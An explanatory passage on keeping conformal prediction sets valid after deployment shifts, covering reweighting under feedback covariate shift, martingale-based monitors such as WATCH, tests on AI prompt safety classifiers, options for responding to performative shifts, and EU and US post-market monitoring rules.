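When only the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting the held-out errors can correct the prediction sets before any new outcomes arrive. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends this method to cases where a model's predictions are used to choose the new inputs, as in molecular design.

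Suppose half of the held-out molecules come from a familiar family, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half from an unusual family, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 3. An error threshold of 2.4 gives 90% coverage. If 80% of the molecules the model proposes are unusual, coverage falls to 84%. Counting each unusual held-out molecule 1.6 times and each familiar one 0.4 times raises the threshold to about 2.6 and restores 90% coverage.

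With feedback, the old and new cases are not independent, because the training data influenced which molecules the model proposed. The generalised method accounts for this dependence and gives valid prediction sets with any regression model. Like ordinary reweighting, it doesn't cover predictions that change the outcome itself.

The operator also has to estimate the weights, commonly by training a second model to distinguish old cases from new ones and giving more weight to old cases that resemble new ones. Leong (2026) tested this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* on four classifiers that screen prompts to AI models for harmful content. For three of them, the second model separated old from new perfectly, because each prompt had hundreds or thousands of numerical features and there were only a few hundred prompts. Every old case then got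 the same minimum weight. This is equivalent to no weighting, so the correction had no effect, and the software gave no warning.

Compressing the features to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights helped in the cases tested. On one type of shift, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for one classifier and from 69% to 89.5% for another, against a target of 90%. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both. The result is encouraging but hard to generalise, because the held-out prompts were all harmless and the later ones all harmful. Reweighting by inputs doesn't guarantee coverage when the outcomes change like that. Leong also did not measure whether the corrected sets were still small enough to be useful. Checking the weights takes little effort, and if they are all equal although the inputs have clearly changed, the correction isn't working.

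### Betting against the old calibration

A monitor can also test whether the reweighted sets fit the new outcomes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this with a martingale, which it explains as a gambler's wealth in a fair game. For each new case, the monitor computes p, the share of held-out errors that are larger than the new error. If the new cases resemble the old ones, every value of p is equally likely, but the gambler bets that some values are more likely than others.

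One possible bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 − p. An unusually large error with p = 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45, and an unusually small one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. As long as nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so her expected wealth doesn't grow. If the monitor raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 100 times its starting value, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. In the demand example, a gambler who made this bet every time would typically trigger the alarm after about 50 published outcomes.

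WATCH weights the held-out cases so that it can adapt to a mild change in the inputs without raising an alarm. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct for. If only the main one does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. On three real datasets where this relation changed, the main monitor took between 116 and 190 cases on average to detect the change, while a method that tracked missed outcomes directly took between 537 and 803.

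This diagnosis doesn't identify what caused the change. A new strain of bacteria and a hospital's own sepsis alerts can both change how often patients with given symptoms develop sepsis. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the hospital still needs a comparison group to find out which one caused the change.

Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory by adding a missing condition, that the data may depend on past cases but not on their order. The correction doesn't affect their experiments. It would matter to a platform that wanted to treat some user reactions as normal and raise an alarm only for others, because order can affect those reactions. A user who is tired of the last ten videos, for example, is reacting to which videos came most recently.

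False alarms can also come from an unrepresentative baseline. Leong's monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with a fixed reference sample. In 86.8% of 800 simulated streams containing a shift, it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a parallel stream without a shift. These were large shifts, mostly from harmless to harmful prompts. When Leong tested the monitor for one classifier on harmless prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. An operator should therefore set alarm thresholds using the full variety of normal traffic.

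### Choosing a response

An operator who finds a performative shift may not need to undo it, since the system may be meant to change outcomes. But the operator does need uncertainty estimates that hold under the new conditions, and the best way to get them depends on how people react to the system.

| Response | Conditions that favor it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate on fresh outcomes | Outcomes arrive quickly, and people react to the forecast rather than the set | A poor forecast stays in place |
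| Widen the sets | Misses are dangerous, and the reaction has a known limit | The sets may stop excluding anything |
| Make smaller or less frequent updates | People act against the forecast or react slowly | Existing errors last longer |
| Reduce the system's influence | Feedback is strong, and the influence isn't the system's purpose | People lose some of the benefit of the predictions |
| Withdraw the system | Errors could do serious harm before anything else works | People may not return to their old behavior |

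Widening the interval is the only way to keep the system running unchanged without waiting for data, so it makes sense as a first step while the operator investigates. In the demand example, a company that is sure the reaction will move average demand by no more than 1 can publish 2 ± 2.28 from the start.

Smaller updates cause smaller reactions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend staying close to the model that produced the data, and in their linear model the extra squared error from an update grows with the square of the update's size. If L is 0.5, changing the forecast by 1 moves the outcome by 0.5 and adds 0.25 to the squared error of a model fitted to the old data. Changing the forecast by 0.5 adds about 0.06.

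Small updates can also help retraining settle if people act against the forecast, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy. Smaller steps can then make the swings smaller, much as smoothing can for a vehicle's safety radius. But if each unit of forecast adds 1.5 units to the outcome, retraining still moves away from equilibrium, only more slowly.

When self-fulfilling feedback is strong, the operator has to weaken the feedback itself, as Mahrous and Di Pietro also advise when L is 1 or more. Suppose a lender finds that each percentage point of predicted risk adds 1.5 points to the default rate because the lender raises interest rates so steeply. If it halves the increase in interest and the effect on defaults also halves, the figure falls to 0.75 and retraining can settle. Similarly, a platform could let each click have less effect on a user's feed.

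Withdrawal is the safest choice if a car's planner can no longer find a route outside its safety margins, or if a medical model turns out to harm patients. But people will react to the withdrawal too. Doctors who have relied on an alert for two years may be slower to notice sepsis without it than they were before its release, and old data can't show how much slower. If there is no emergency, the operator can withdraw the system region by region in random order, which limits the damage if withdrawal is a mistake and lets the operator measure the system's effect.

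### What the law requires after release

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime (Article 72). Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement does not cover a fixed model whose users adapt to it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so when these duties apply depends on amendments to the act.

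The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor quality, performance and safety for as long as a device is in use. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes to an AI device, including how the manufacturer will test each change. Such a plan could require the manufacturer to collect new calibration data after every update.

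The EU's 2022 rules on approving fully automated driving systems require manufacturers to monitor the systems in service and report safety-relevant events. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Crash reports come too late to warn that other drivers have started accepting shorter gaps in traffic.

These rules mainly require companies to watch for harm and poor performance. They do not generally require a comparison group or randomized predictions, so a company can comply without learning whether its system caused a change in the data.
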